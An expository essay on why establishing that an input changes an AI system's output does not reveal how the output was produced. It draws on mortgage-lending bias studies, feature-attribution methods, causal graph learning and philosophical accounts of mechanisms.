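# Causal effects and causal mechanisms in explaining what AI systems output

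## Asking what changed an output and asking how it was produced

A causal effect is the difference in an outcome when a variable is set to one value rather than another and everything else is left to run as usual. A causal mechanism is the organised set of parts and steps by which a cause produces its effect. People who study artificial intelligence (AI) want to know both which changes to a system alter its output and how the system gets from input to output. Evidence of an effect usually takes much less work to get, and it is easy to mistake for evidence of a mechanism.

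Suppose a lender uses a computer model to decide mortgage applications, and the model rejects one. An employee changes only the postcode and runs the model again, and it approves the application. Repeating both runs gives the same results. The postcode therefore made the difference, but nobody at the lender can say how the model used it.

Several different processes would give this pair of answers. The model may add a penalty for areas where past borrowers fell behind on their payments. It may use the postcode to estimate what the house is worth, and so how much the lender could recover by selling it. The old postcode may conflict with another entry on the form, such as the employer's address, and the mismatch may count against the application. Or the postcode may serve as a stand-in for race. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022) gives the zip code as the textbook example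 of such a proxy, because American lenders used it to discriminate by race in the illegal practice of redlining. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) considers a present-day version, in which a lender's model puts heavy weight on zip code when a less discriminatory model based on credit scores would cost about the same. Depending on which process it found, a lender might correct a typing error, buy better house-price data or stop using the model.

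The case is fictional, but *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on real mortgage applications that American lenders had refused in 2023. The researchers made two versions of each application, keeping the applicant's income, loan and debts the same. One version kept the applicant's own census tract (a small area used for census statistics), where Black, Hispanic or Asian residents made up a large share of the population. The other described a mostly White tract in the same metropolitan area with nearly the same relative income. The researchers gave 8,373 such pairs to four small, openly available AI models, and three of the four refused the minority-area version significantly more often. The widest gap was for Hispanic areas in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the minority-area versions and 34.0% of the mostly White ones.

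Both versions describe the same applicant, so the gap must come from the neighbourhood fields. The area's relative income and its minority share changed together, so the gap measures their combined effect. The set-up may also have affected the size of the gap, because the files contained no credit scores or savings. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the models may have relied on the neighbourhood more than they would have with a full file.

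These results don't show how the neighbourhood led to the refusals. The researchers also asked the models for reasons, but those reasons are outputs too, and the neighbourhood changed them along with the decisions. In about half of the comparisons, one model listed credit history as a problem more often for minority areas, although the files contained no credit history. Agarwal and colleagues leave the question of why the models respond this way to future work, and suggest looking inside the models.

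### Three questions about one refusal

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether A is correlated with B, whether changing A changes B, and by what steps A leads to B.

We can tell from past records whether two things occur together. The lender's files might show that refusals cluster in one postcode. But people there may have low incomes, and a low income both limits where they can live and gets them refused. Statisticians call a factor that influences both of the things under study a confounder. Here, income could produce the cluster even if the model ignored the postcode completely.

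Finding out whether changing A changes B requires an intervention, which sets a variable from outside and overrides whatever normally determines it. The applicant's address normally determines the postcode on the form. When the staff member types in a different postcode, only that field changes, while the applicant's address, income and debts stay the same. Moving house would be a different intervention, because it would also change the property and its price.

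Such a clean comparison is rarely possible with people, because no patient can both take a drug and not take it. In a randomised experiment, researchers instead compare groups, deciding by chance who receives the treatment and who goes into a control group without it. *Notes on Causation, Comparison, and Regression* (2023) explains that chance tends to produce groups that are similar in ways researchers can and cannot observe, so that the only systematic difference left is the treatment. The control group often gets a placebo, which looks like the treatment but lacks its active ingredient, because people who know which group they are in may do better or worse as a result (*Patterns, predictions, and actions*, 2021).

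A randomised experiment normally measures an average effect. A counterfactual concerns a single case, such as what would have happened to this applicant, on this occasion, if the postcode had been different. Nobody can look up the answer for a patient, but if software always returns the same output for the same input, anyone with access can find the answer by changing the postcode and running the file again. Agarwal and colleagues set up their models in this way, so each of their pairs answers a counterfactual about one file as well as adding to the average. Many AI products choose their words partly at random, so a single changed answer may be due to chance. To account for this, a tester has to run each version many times or hold the random draws fixed.

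Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, place questions like these on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder. Association is at the bottom, intervention is above it and counterfactuals are at the top. Evidence from a lower rung is never enough to support a claim on a higher one. The question "By what steps?" has no rung of its own. If the lender knew what the answer would have been for every applicant on file under every postcode in the country, those counterfactuals would still form only a table of inputs and outputs, without the steps that led from one to the other.

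This problem is familiar in other sciences. *Experimental Designs for Identifying Causal Mechanisms (with discussions)* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) reports a common complaint that experiments in medicine and social science establish average effects but cannot explain how the effects come about. *Testing Mechanisms* (2024) gives an example. Most men in Saudi Arabia underestimate how open other men are to women working outside the home, and an experiment that told men what others believe led to more job applications by women later on. The increase alone doesn't show whether the extra applications all came through a job-search service offered at the time of the experiment or whether the information also changed behaviour in other ways.

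### What a neural network is

In the Saudi case, nobody measured the steps in between, which took place in people's homes and minds. Those steps are easier to trace in a traditional lending program, because a programmer wrote its rules and anyone can find the lines that mention a postcode. Most current AI systems are neural networks, which have no lines of code stating what they do with a postcode.

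A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Numbers that represent the input pass through a series of layers and come out as numbers that represent the answer. Each layer consists of many small units, which engineers call neurons after the brain cells that loosely inspired them. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. A unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection, adds up the products, applies a simple rule to the total, and passes on the result, called its activation.

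Suppose a unit receives 0.5 for the applicant's income and 1 for a postcode inside a certain district. The weights are 2 and −3, and the rule turns negative totals into zero. The total is 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 1 = −2, so the activation is 0. For a postcode outside the district the second input is 0, the total is 1, and the activation is 1. A whole network repeats this on a vast scale. Write a₀ for the input and aₖ for the list of activations at layer k. Then

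aₖ = fₖ(aₖ₋₁),

where fₖ is the arithmetic of layer k, and the activations of the last layer are the output. The weights stay the same from one applicant to the next, while the activations are different for each.

According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an algorithm adjusts a network's weights during training when the network makes mistakes, and the patterns that its layers come to detect emerge from the data. In an image network, the early layers may respond to edges and the deeper ones to faces, though nobody programmed them to do so.

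A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its weights start out random. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) describes how the network receives a snippet of text and predicts the next word, after which a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely. This process repeats trillions of times. Large language models have billions of weights, and some have trillions. A lender can use one as an underwriter by writing out the application as text and asking for a decision. The model then continues the text with an approval or a denial. The four models in the mortgage experiment produced their decisions this way.

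### A black box that its owner can open

In ordinary engineering, a black box is a device that people can study only through its inputs and outputs. Some AI models fit that description because the companies that own them keep their internals private. But researchers also use the term for networks that anyone can download and inspect. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, attributes this use to the networks' complexity, which makes it hard to determine how particular inputs lead to particular predictions even when the whole network is visible.

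Suppose the lender that refused the applicant owns its model outright. It can print every weight, record every activation with the old postcode and with the new one, and subtract one set of activations from the other. It then has a complete list of what differed inside the model between the refusal and the approval, but no idea what those differences mean. An activation that rose halfway through the network might track house prices in the area, the race of the people who live there, a mismatch with the employer's address, or something people have no word for. Quanta Magazine compares the situation to having a perfect map of someone's brain and an electrode on every neuron, but still no explanation.

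When researchers in medicine and social science don't know how a cause produces its effect, they usually lack the necessary measurements. AI researchers, by contrast, can record every computation in a neural network and still not understand how it produced an output.

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) show how much researchers can learn from a full record of a model's computation. They wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that were identical except that one had a name common among Black Americans and the other a name common among White Americans. They gave the pairs to Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model with 48 layers. Its decisions did not differ by name, but its activations did, and the average gap between the two groups grew from layer to layer until just before the end.

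They then tested whether the gap could change decisions by adding it back into the activations at several times its normal size. At sensitive layers nearly all the decisions flipped, though far more readily in one direction than in the other. Changing a name shifts the activations much less on average, so this test shows more about what the gap can do to a decision than about what it does in ordinary use. Finally, they tried to break the gap down into recognisable features using a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses activations as a longer list of mostly zero components in the hope that each will be easier to interpret. They could not trace the racial difference to any specific features, even though they had every activation value and knew that these values could change the decision.

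Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what such numbers mean. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a recent survey of the field, contrasts it with behavioural study, which uses only pairs of inputs and outputs from a finite set of tests. The survey points out that two models can match on every such pair and still compute their answers in radically different ways, one with features that hold up in new conditions and the other with brittle shortcuts. It also notes that input attribution, a popular family of methods that score each part of the input by its influence on the output, identifies which inputs matter but not how the model uses them. For the refused applicant, these methods would rank the postcode among the most influential inputs, but the lender already knew that the postcode mattered.

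The claim to test, then, is that establishing a causal effect on an output does not establish how the output was produced. Joshi and colleagues make a version of this claim even about changes made inside a network. If altering some activations changes whether a language model declines a harmful request, they argue, the result supports the claim that intervening at this point changes the behaviour under the conditions tested, but it does not show that anyone has found the mechanism.

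The general claim could still be wrong. Researchers can intervene on a network's inputs and activations as often as they like and in any combination, which no physician can do with a patient. With enough interventions and the right assumptions, they might rule out every process but one. Even if the claim is true, it may matter less than it seems to if effects alone can give lenders, regulators and applicants what they need.

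## What a causal effect is and what it leaves out

Statisticians express a causal effect as a subtraction. For the refused mortgage application, write Y(old) for the model's answer with the original postcode and Y(new) for its answer with the replacement, counting an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0. These are the application's potential outcomes, the results it would have under each setting of the postcode. The effect of the new postcode on this application, relative to the old one, is

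Y(new) − Y(old) = 1 − 0 = 1.

The definition of a causal effect has to include the comparison. As Holland (1986) notes in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. A third postcode might have given a different result. The definition leaves out the process that produced the two answers.

### From one case to an average

Nobody can observe both potential outcomes of one case, which Holland called the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. One of the two ways around it that he described is to assume that the case stays the same between trials, as people do when they flick a light switch on and off to see whether it controls the lamp. Comparing two runs of a program relies on the same assumption, which would fail if the first run affected the second.

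The other way is to settle for an average. Let Y(1) be a person's outcome with a treatment and Y(0) the outcome without it. The average effect is

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)],

where E stands for the average over the whole population. The two averages on the right can come from different people, provided that the groups are comparable. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, give the example of a job-training course, where motivation may be a confounder because it makes people more likely both to enrol and to find work.

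Tossing a coin to decide who enrols removes the problem. The average outcome of those who took the course then estimates E[Y(1)] for everyone, the average outcome of the rest estimates E[Y(0)], and the first minus the second estimates the average effect. This calculation uses no information about what happened between enrolment and the job. The estimate would be just as good whether the course taught a skill, added a certificate to people's CVs or introduced them to employers.

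Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, expresses the same idea in different notation. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of outcome y when somebody sets the variable X to the value x. The operation do(x) replaces the rule that normally determines X with the constant x and leaves every other rule unchanged. The average effect of a treatment is then E[Y | do(X = 1)] − E[Y | do(X = 0)].

The "do" distinguishes intervention from association. Suppose a model decides on income alone, and refuses 30% of all applicants but 70% of those from one poor postcode. Then P(refusal | postcode) is 0.7. But if somebody entered that postcode on every form, no decision would change, so P(refusal | do(postcode)) is 0.3.

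Pearl calls a causal quantity identifiable when any two models that satisfy the stated assumptions and fit the same data must give it the same value. He adds that the models' "functional details" do not matter. So researchers can establish an effect even when several accounts of the process remain possible.

An average effect can also differ from the effect in a particular case. Wang and colleagues borrow an example in which someone offers you $10,000 for predicting a coin flip, and you guess heads and lose. Both guesses had the same chance of winning, so the average effect of guessing heads rather than tails is zero, but on this flip tails would have won you $10,000. Even a randomised experiment usually can't show what would have happened to a particular person under the other option, because that depends on how the person's two potential outcomes are related, and nobody ever sees both.

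### Two programs with the same answers

A tester can try every input to software and see every potential outcome, so software is a good case for checking whether a complete set of effects would reveal the process.

Suppose a lender's software checks whether each file is complete. A file may contain an employer's letter (x = 1 if it does, 0 if not) and a payslip (y = 1 or 0). The software should flag a file that has exactly one of the two. Two programmers write it differently:

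- Program A computes (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y). It checks whether the file has at least one record and whether it has both, and flags the file if it has at least one but not both.
- Program B computes (x AND NOT y) OR (y AND NOT x). It looks for a letter without a payslip and for a payslip without a letter, and flags the file if it finds either.

| x | y | Program A | Program B | A with "x AND y" forced to 0 | B with "x AND NOT y" forced to 0 |
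|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **1** | 0 |

Only four kinds of file are possible, and both programs give the same output for each. Every input therefore has the same effects in both programs, and no input test can tell them apart. Adding a letter to a file without a payslip turns the flag on, and adding one to a file with a payslip turns it off. If half the files have a payslip, the average effect of the letter is zero in both programs, even though the letter changes the answer for every file.

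Tests on the internal steps can tell A and B apart, as the last two columns show. If we force A's "x AND y" step to 0, A wrongly flags a file that has both records, because only that step prevented the flag. If we force B's "x AND NOT y" step to 0, B misses a file with a letter and no payslip. Switching off a step in B never causes a mistake on a file with both records, because both of B's checks are already 0 for that file.

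These internal tests also measure effects, in this case the effects of a step on the output. They can separate A and B because the two programs have different steps, although they have the same inputs. But the tester had to read the code to know what the steps were. The tests also don't rule out every other program. For example, a third program could compute (x OR y) AND (NOT x OR NOT y), and forcing its last bracket to 1 would produce the same mistake as in A. A later section discusses how many such alternatives fit a trained neural network.

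### Refused for two reasons

Testing one input at a time can make a real cause look irrelevant. Suppose a lender's program refuses anyone whose income is too low or whose debts are too high, and an applicant fails on both counts. Raising only the income has zero effect on the decision, because the debts are still too high, and cutting only the debts has zero effect because the income is still too low.

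Holland says that a cause has a "null effect" when the outcome occurs with it and without it, and that in practice such comparisons serve to rule out possible causes. Here that procedure would rule out both the income and the debts, and leave the refusal without any cause. The answer is to change both together, which brings an approval. But a tester who doesn't know which fields to combine may have a long search, since a form with just 20 yes-or-no fields can be filled in more than a million ways. (An effect can also come out at zero because it travels along two routes that cancel, which is a separate problem.)

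Wang and colleagues define the probability of necessity as the probability that, among people who had both the cause and the outcome, the outcome would have been absent without the cause. The probability of sufficiency is the probability that, among people who had neither, the cause would have brought about the outcome. Among refused applicants with both low income and high debts, high debts have a necessity of 0, because the low income would have been enough for a refusal. Among approved applicants, high debts have a sufficiency of 1, because they would always have led to a refusal. An applicant with both problems would still have been refused without the high debts, so useful advice on what to change would have to mention income as well.

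The applicant might want to know which fact triggered the refusal, and even a full table of combinations doesn't show this. One program may check the debts first and stop as soon as it finds a problem, without reading the income. Another may find a problem with the income first and never check the debts. The table is the same for both programs because they give the same decision on every possible form.

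Epidemiologists use the sufficient-component cause framework to list the sets of conditions that are each enough to produce an outcome. Wang and colleagues call it a mechanistic representation of causation. They leave it out of their comparison because it answers somewhat different questions from those about interventions, and because the causal graphs they review can't express several of its quantities.

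### A model's answer and a patient's risk

So far the outcome has been a program's output. People often want to know about a different outcome, such as whether a patient will live, and a feature's effect on a model's output can be very different from its effect on the patient.

The best-known example dates from the mid-1990s, when a team that included Rich Caruana trained models on the records of pneumonia patients to predict who would die, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One learning program produced the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. According to *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023), the team asked physicians about the rule and learned that asthmatics probably died less often because doctors gave them more care. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*,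 adds that asthmatics often went to intensive care and tended to seek help sooner.

The rule described the records correctly. Changing the asthma entry from "no" to "yes" would lower the predicted risk, which is a causal effect on the output. But a hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know what would happen to an asthmatic patient if it sent that patient home. The danger was that the hospital would send asthmatic patients home because earlier ones had survived in intensive care. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) describes this as users asking a causal question of a model that was not designed to answer one.

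Seeing how the model works doesn't solve this problem. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015) argued for models that people can understand and edit. They used generalised additive models, which add up separate contributions from the features, so anyone can look up what asthma contributes. When Microsoft and Cornell researchers applied this type of model to the old pneumonia data, it learned the same pattern about asthma, which *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* calls "a true pattern in the data". The pattern was now easy to spot, but the model's predictions still reflected how past patients fared under the care they received.

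*Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) demonstrates a repair that deletes the contribution of asthma, so that the model gives asthmatic patients an average risk. This changes the model's output but not the patients' actual risk. Under equal care, their risk may well be above average, as the paper acknowledges. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* criticises this kind of patch because it corrects the terms that look odd while the model is still predicting the wrong quantity. The criticism seems right to the extent that doctors notice only some of the odd terms.

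The difference between a model and the world also affects what can count as a cause. Holland argues that a cause must be something that could have been different for the same person, so schooling can cause a student's test score but race cannot. A name or ethnicity entered on a form can be a cause in this sense because a tester can change it. The resulting effect is only that of the form entry on the model's output.

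### What feature scores measure

LIME and SHAP are two popular input attribution methods that give each input feature a score. LIME fits a simple model, such as a linear formula, that imitates the complicated model on inputs close to the one being explained, and takes the scores from the simple model. SHAP uses Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a payoff or a cost among players. SHAP treats the features as the players and divides the model's output among them.

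Let v(S) be the output we would expect if we knew only the features in the set S. With n features in all, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features. The second bracket is the change in the expected output when we learn feature i as well. The first is a weight that averages this change over all the orders in which we could learn the features.

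Suppose the program that flags incomplete files is given a file with both records, and that each record is present in half of all files, independently of the other. If we know nothing about the file, the expected output is 1/2. If we learn only that it has a letter, or only that it has a payslip, the expected output is still 1/2. Once we know it has both, the expected output is 0. The letter therefore contributes 0 if we learn about it first and −1/2 if we learn about it second, and its score is the average, −1/4. The payslip also scores −1/4. Programs A and B receive identical scores because the calculation uses only their outputs.

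Whether a score describes an effect at all depends on how the method fills in the features that are not in S. Suppose a model refuses everyone with a low income and never reads the postcode. Half of all applicants have low incomes, and they all live in one district, where nobody else lives. Count a refusal as 1, and consider one of the refused applicants:

- If we fill in a missing income from people with the same postcode, the postcode alone makes refusal certain. It raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1 if we learn it first and adds nothing if we learn it second, so it scores 1/4, exactly as much as income.
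- If we fill in a missing income at random from all applicants, the postcode scores 0 and income scores 1/2.

The first method measures association, so it assigns importance to a field the model ignores. The second measures effects on the output. Gao and Zhao (2025) say in *Counterfactual explanability of black-box prediction models* that most existing explanation tools are associational.

Another choice is whether to count causes that affect the output only indirectly. *On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability* (2020) works through a toy example in which smoking influences cancer and a model's output depends only on cancer. Smoking scores 0 if only direct effects count, and 0.0102 if indirect effects count too. Neither score is wrong, but a user who sees only "importance of smoking" won't know whether it includes indirect effects.

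### Learning a causal graph from outputs

In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2025) try to give better explanations to an outside auditor who can see a model's outputs but not its workings. They mostly study image classifiers, whose inputs are pixels. When they applied LIME and SHAP to a network that classifies birds, both methods highlighted areas of the bird's body, but a user could not tell whether the wing's shape or its pattern mattered. So they replace pixels with features people can name, using labels attached to each image.

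A list of named features may leave out something that affects the output, and the missing feature can then act as a confounder. Sani and colleagues give a worked example in which leaving out one cause makes another feature's Shapley value zero, even though that feature affects the output. This happens even with a version of the Shapley value designed to be causal.

Their own method applies an established algorithm called FCI to the labels and the model's outputs for many images. FCI starts with a graph linking every pair of variables, then removes the link between any two that a statistical test finds independent, either on their own or with others held fixed. It then infers the direction of some links from the pattern that remains. An arrow from a feature to the output marks a cause, a two-headed arrow means that something unrecorded influences both, and a small circle means that the data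 are not enough to tell.

The researchers add the assumption that a model's output can't change what is in the picture. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because independence tests on two variables can't show which one causes the other, and even with many variables some causal directions may remain undecided (Buijsman, 2023, *Causal scientific explanations from machine learning*).

To check the method, Sani and colleagues built a classifier for pictures of simple shapes so that only horizontal and vertical bars affected its output. Triangles often appeared with horizontal bars, so they also correlated with the output. When the researchers hid the horizontal bars from the algorithm, it still identified vertical bars as a possible cause, and it correctly linked triangles to the output only through an unrecorded variable. An ordinary importance score would have rated triangles as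 important.

The study also used real images, for which nobody knows the right answer. For the bird classifier, wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape came out most consistently as causes or possible causes. For a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, the leading features were infiltration, effusion (fluid around the lung) and atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue). The X-ray analysis used only 240 images and a network that was right about 75% of the time. Both sets of results are plausible, but that isn't strong evidence that they're correct, since a network can rely on features that no radiologist would choose.

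The method assumes that two variables have no causal link if they look independent in the data. The program that flags incomplete files violates this assumption. If each record is present in half the files at random, knowing only whether the letter is present doesn't help predict the flag, and the same is true of the payslip. The algorithm would therefore remove both links, as if neither record affected the flag. A tester who could choose the inputs would find the mistake in four runs, and Sani and colleagues note that simulated interventions, where possible, may be more informative than passive data.

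When the assumptions hold, the graph separates features that change the output from features that merely accompany it, which many importance scores don't do. But an arrow from wing pattern to "sparrow" stands for everything between the bird's wing and the network's answer, including the pixels and every layer. Programs A and B would have the same graph, with one arrow from the letter to the flag and another from the payslip to the flag.

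## What counts as a mechanism

An arrow from the letter to the flag means that the letter affects the flag. Asking for the mechanism means asking for at least some of the details between cause and effect, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Philosophers disagree about which details those are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, they have mostly tried to describe how scientists use the word rather than list conditions that every mechanism must meet.

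### What an arrow leaves out

The American philosopher Wesley Salmon argued in 1984 that the missing detail is a continuous physical process that runs from the cause to the effect. A causal process can carry a mark, as a car carries a scratch on its door from one town to the next. A shadow isn't a causal process, because a shadow that bends as it crosses a kerb returns to its old shape on the other side. When two processes meet and both remain changed afterwards, Salmon calls the meeting an interaction. He later replaced marks with exchanges of conserved quantities, such as energy.

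The lender's computer contains continuous processes, since currents run through its chips from the moment someone enters the postcode. But a description of those currents as carriers of marks or energy would look much the same whether the model used the postcode to estimate a house price or to stand in for race. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) similarly object in *Thinking about Mechanisms* that Salmon's account has little to offer biology on the different ways things bring about change.

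"Thinking about Mechanisms" (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) gives one of the most widely cited accounts, defining mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Entities are the parts, and activities are what the parts do, such as binding, rotating or repelling. On this view, pneumonia is strictly cured by what penicillin does rather than by the penicillin itself.

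Machamer and colleagues illustrate the idea with a nerve cell, whose inside at rest is about 70 millivolts more negative than its outside. A wave of positive charge spreading along the cell repels a positively charged, corkscrew-shaped section of a protein in the cell's membrane. The corkscrew rotates and opens a pore. Other sections of the protein move into the pore, and their charges let only sodium ions through. These ions flow in and make the inside more positive. Each step makes it possible to understand the next. If biologists couldn't say what the corkscrew does, the account would have what Machamer and colleagues call a missing arrow, even if it named every part correctly.

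James Woodward's *What Is a Mechanism? A Counterfactual Account* (2002) describes a mechanism in terms of further causal effects. Each part of a mechanism follows a rule that still holds when someone changes the part's inputs, and it must be possible to change one part's rule without changing the others. Program A, which flags incomplete files, meets this standard. Forcing its "x AND y" step to 0 leaves the "x OR y" step working normally. Structural causal models express the same idea mathematically.

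Woodward's account suits software because it doesn't require that anything push or flow. Machamer and colleagues would object that a list of inputs, outputs and changes of state omits the activity that produces the changes. The two views are closer for a neural network than for a cell, because "multiply by 2 and add" is both a rule and a complete description of what a unit does.

Organisation matters on all these accounts. A clock can't be expected to keep time if its gears are swapped, whereas a heap of sand weighs the same however its grains are arranged. Program A is like the clock. If its programmer had joined the two checks with OR instead of AND NOT, it would flag every file that has at least one record.

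### How a model came about and how it works

Philosophers call an explanation of how something came about etiological, and an explanation of how something that already exists works constitutive. For example, an explanation of how children develop the ability to remember particular events is etiological, while an explanation of how people store such memories is constitutive. For a neural network, an etiological explanation is mainly about its training, and a constitutive one is about the computation that the trained network carries out.

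CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images from the internet with their accompanying text, shows the difference between a causal effect and a mechanism. When researchers stuck a paper label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A method that highlights important parts of the image would pick out the label, but it wouldn't show why the label outweighed the fruit. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, report that researchers then looked inside CLIP and found units that respond to both images and written words. This finding made the mistake easy to explain and allowed researchers to predict similar ones. The training data help explain why such units developed, since pictures on the internet often contain writing that matches their captions.

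It is possible to know how a model acquired a behaviour without knowing how it computes its output, and vice versa. Suppose the lender's model penalises the refused applicant's old postcode because it learned from decades of decisions by loan officers who avoided the area. From this history, the lender can tell which records to distrust, but not whether the trained model subtracts points for the area itself or infers the applicant's race from it and subtracts points for that. Equally, the lender could have a perfect account of the computation and still not know that the penalty came from the loan officers' decisions.

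Kästner and Crook add that programmers cannot answer either question just by knowing their own design. Programmers choose the number of layers and the learning algorithm, but a constitutive explanation has to describe the organisation that emerges during training.

### Deciding which parts belong

Some of the changes inside a system while it works contribute nothing to the result. Blood flow in the brain rises when people perform a mental task, but that alone doesn't make the extra blood part of the explanation of how they do it. Philosophers call the relation between a mechanism and its genuine parts constitutive relevance.

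Carl Craver, who co-wrote *Thinking about Mechanisms*, proposed a test for whether something is part of a mechanism, called mutual manipulability. We have good reason to count something as a part if we can change the behaviour of the whole by intervening on the part, and change the part by intervening on the whole. For example, damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, disrupts memory for events, and asking people to memorise something changes the activity of the hippocampus.

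The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the test as a sufficient condition, so a part that fails it may still belong to the mechanism. For example, switching off the program's income check doesn't change the result for the applicant with both a low income and high debts, because the debt check still produces a refusal, but the income check is still part of the program.

Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, argue that the test is incoherent. An intervention in Woodward's sense affects the outcome only through the variable that the experimenter sets. But remembering consists of what the parts of the brain do, so any intervention on remembering also changes some of those parts directly, which makes it "fat-handed". An experimenter therefore cannot change the remembering first and then see whether the hippocampus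 changes as a result. The half of the test that runs from the whole to the part requires exactly this experiment, so nobody can perform it.

In *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited* (2021), Craver, Glennan and Povich reply that experimenters intervene on the starting conditions of the whole, for instance by giving someone a list to memorise, and don't need to intervene on the whole itself. They then measure the part. In a separate experiment, they alter the part and measure the result. Both experiments test for ordinary causal effects, and together they provide evidence that the part lies causally between the start of the process and its end.

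The reply works well for neural networks, where both experiments are routine. A tester changes the postcode and records how an activation responds, then sets the activation directly and records how the answer responds. However, when every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next, a new postcode will shift a large share of the activations, and changing almost any of those will shift the model's output at least slightly. Most of the network could then pass the test, which would not show what any single unit contributes.

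The two experiments may also involve changes of very different sizes. In Tripathy and Buckmann's study of applicants' names, both experiments gave positive results, but the shift that flipped decisions was much larger than the shift a name produces.

### A complete printout

Suppose the lender stops trying to pick out parts and prints the whole computation, from the numbers that represent the application, through every multiplication, addition and activation in order, to the refusal. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this the "straightforward explanation" of an output. Every network has one, and it amounts to a formal proof that this input gives this output.

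Hardly anyone who read the printout would feel they understood the refusal, even though it seems to have everything the accounts above require. The units are entities, and multiplying and adding are activities. Their organisation is explicit, and no step is missing from start to finish. Anyone who wants to know what would happen if one activation were different can change the number and redo the calculation.

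Length is part of the problem. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights and performs roughly one multiplication per weight for each piece of text it processes. At 50 multiplications to a page, the record for a single word would fill about 3.5 billion pages. Each printout also covers only one application. Ayonrinde and Jaburi link understanding to compression: a short formula gives the position of a pendulum at any time and so replaces an endless table of positions. A printout is like one row of the table. (Compression isn't enough by itself, as they acknowledge, because a zip file is no easier to understand than the original.)

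The printout also lacks labels. The arithmetic of a single unit is easy to follow when we know that one number stands for income and another for the postcode, but nobody has assigned such meanings to the numbers deep inside a trained network. An explanation needs several levels, and the printout has only the lowest. Machamer and colleagues make a related point about cells when they argue that nobody properly understands the sodium channel without knowing its role in sending signals from one nerve cell to another.

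The neuroscientist David Marr described three levels at which people can understand a machine that processes information:

- The computational level concerns what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute.
- The algorithmic level concerns how the machine represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that lead from one to the other.
- The implementation level concerns how a physical device carries out those steps.

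Programs A and B are the same at the computational level, because both flag files with exactly one record, but they differ at the algorithmic level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi place a network's matrix multiplications at the implementation level, where researchers already know essentially everything. The lender's question about whether the model estimates house prices or acts as a proxy for race belongs to the algorithmic level. The printout contains the information needed to answer it, but someone would still have to work out the algorithm from that information.

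How much detail an explanation of a mechanism needs depends on its purpose. Machamer and colleagues observe that every field stops at parts it regards as unproblematic, so molecular biologists rarely use quantum physics to explain a chemical bond. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise argue that a rough account may be enough to steer a model, while a guarantee about a safety-critical system requires a much more precise one.

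### Possible and actual mechanisms

An explanation can be clear and complete but still wrong. In 1954 James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, adapted an idea of the physicist George Gamow to explain how cells put amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, in the right order. He proposed that RNA, a molecule related to DNA, has holes of different shapes, and that each amino acid falls into the hole that fits it. The proposal was wrong, even though it named parts and activities that could do the job and agreed with the evidence of the time.

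Researchers then found that the RNA in ribosomes, where cells assemble proteins, is very similar across species whose DNA differs greatly, so it couldn't supply enough different sets of holes for all their proteins. In the actual mechanism, one kind of RNA carries a copy of the sequence from the DNA, and another kind delivers each amino acid by bonding to the matching place on the copy. Machamer and colleagues use the case to distinguish accounts of how something could work from accounts of how it actually works. They think the holes still made protein synthesis intelligible, because an explanation can be intelligible without being correct. Judging an explanation of an AI system by whether it makes sense is therefore risky.

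Behavioural evidence, like internal evidence, can rule out a possible mechanism. Psychologists have long inferred the structure of mental processes from how long people take to do different tasks. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) urge AI researchers to make more use of behavioural evidence, including unusual cases, patterns of breakdown and other signatures of particular algorithms. For example, two lending programs can make the same decisions even if one checks debts first and the other checks income first. But the program that checks debts first can reject an applicant with high debts and a good income without checking income, and a precise enough clock could detect the difference.

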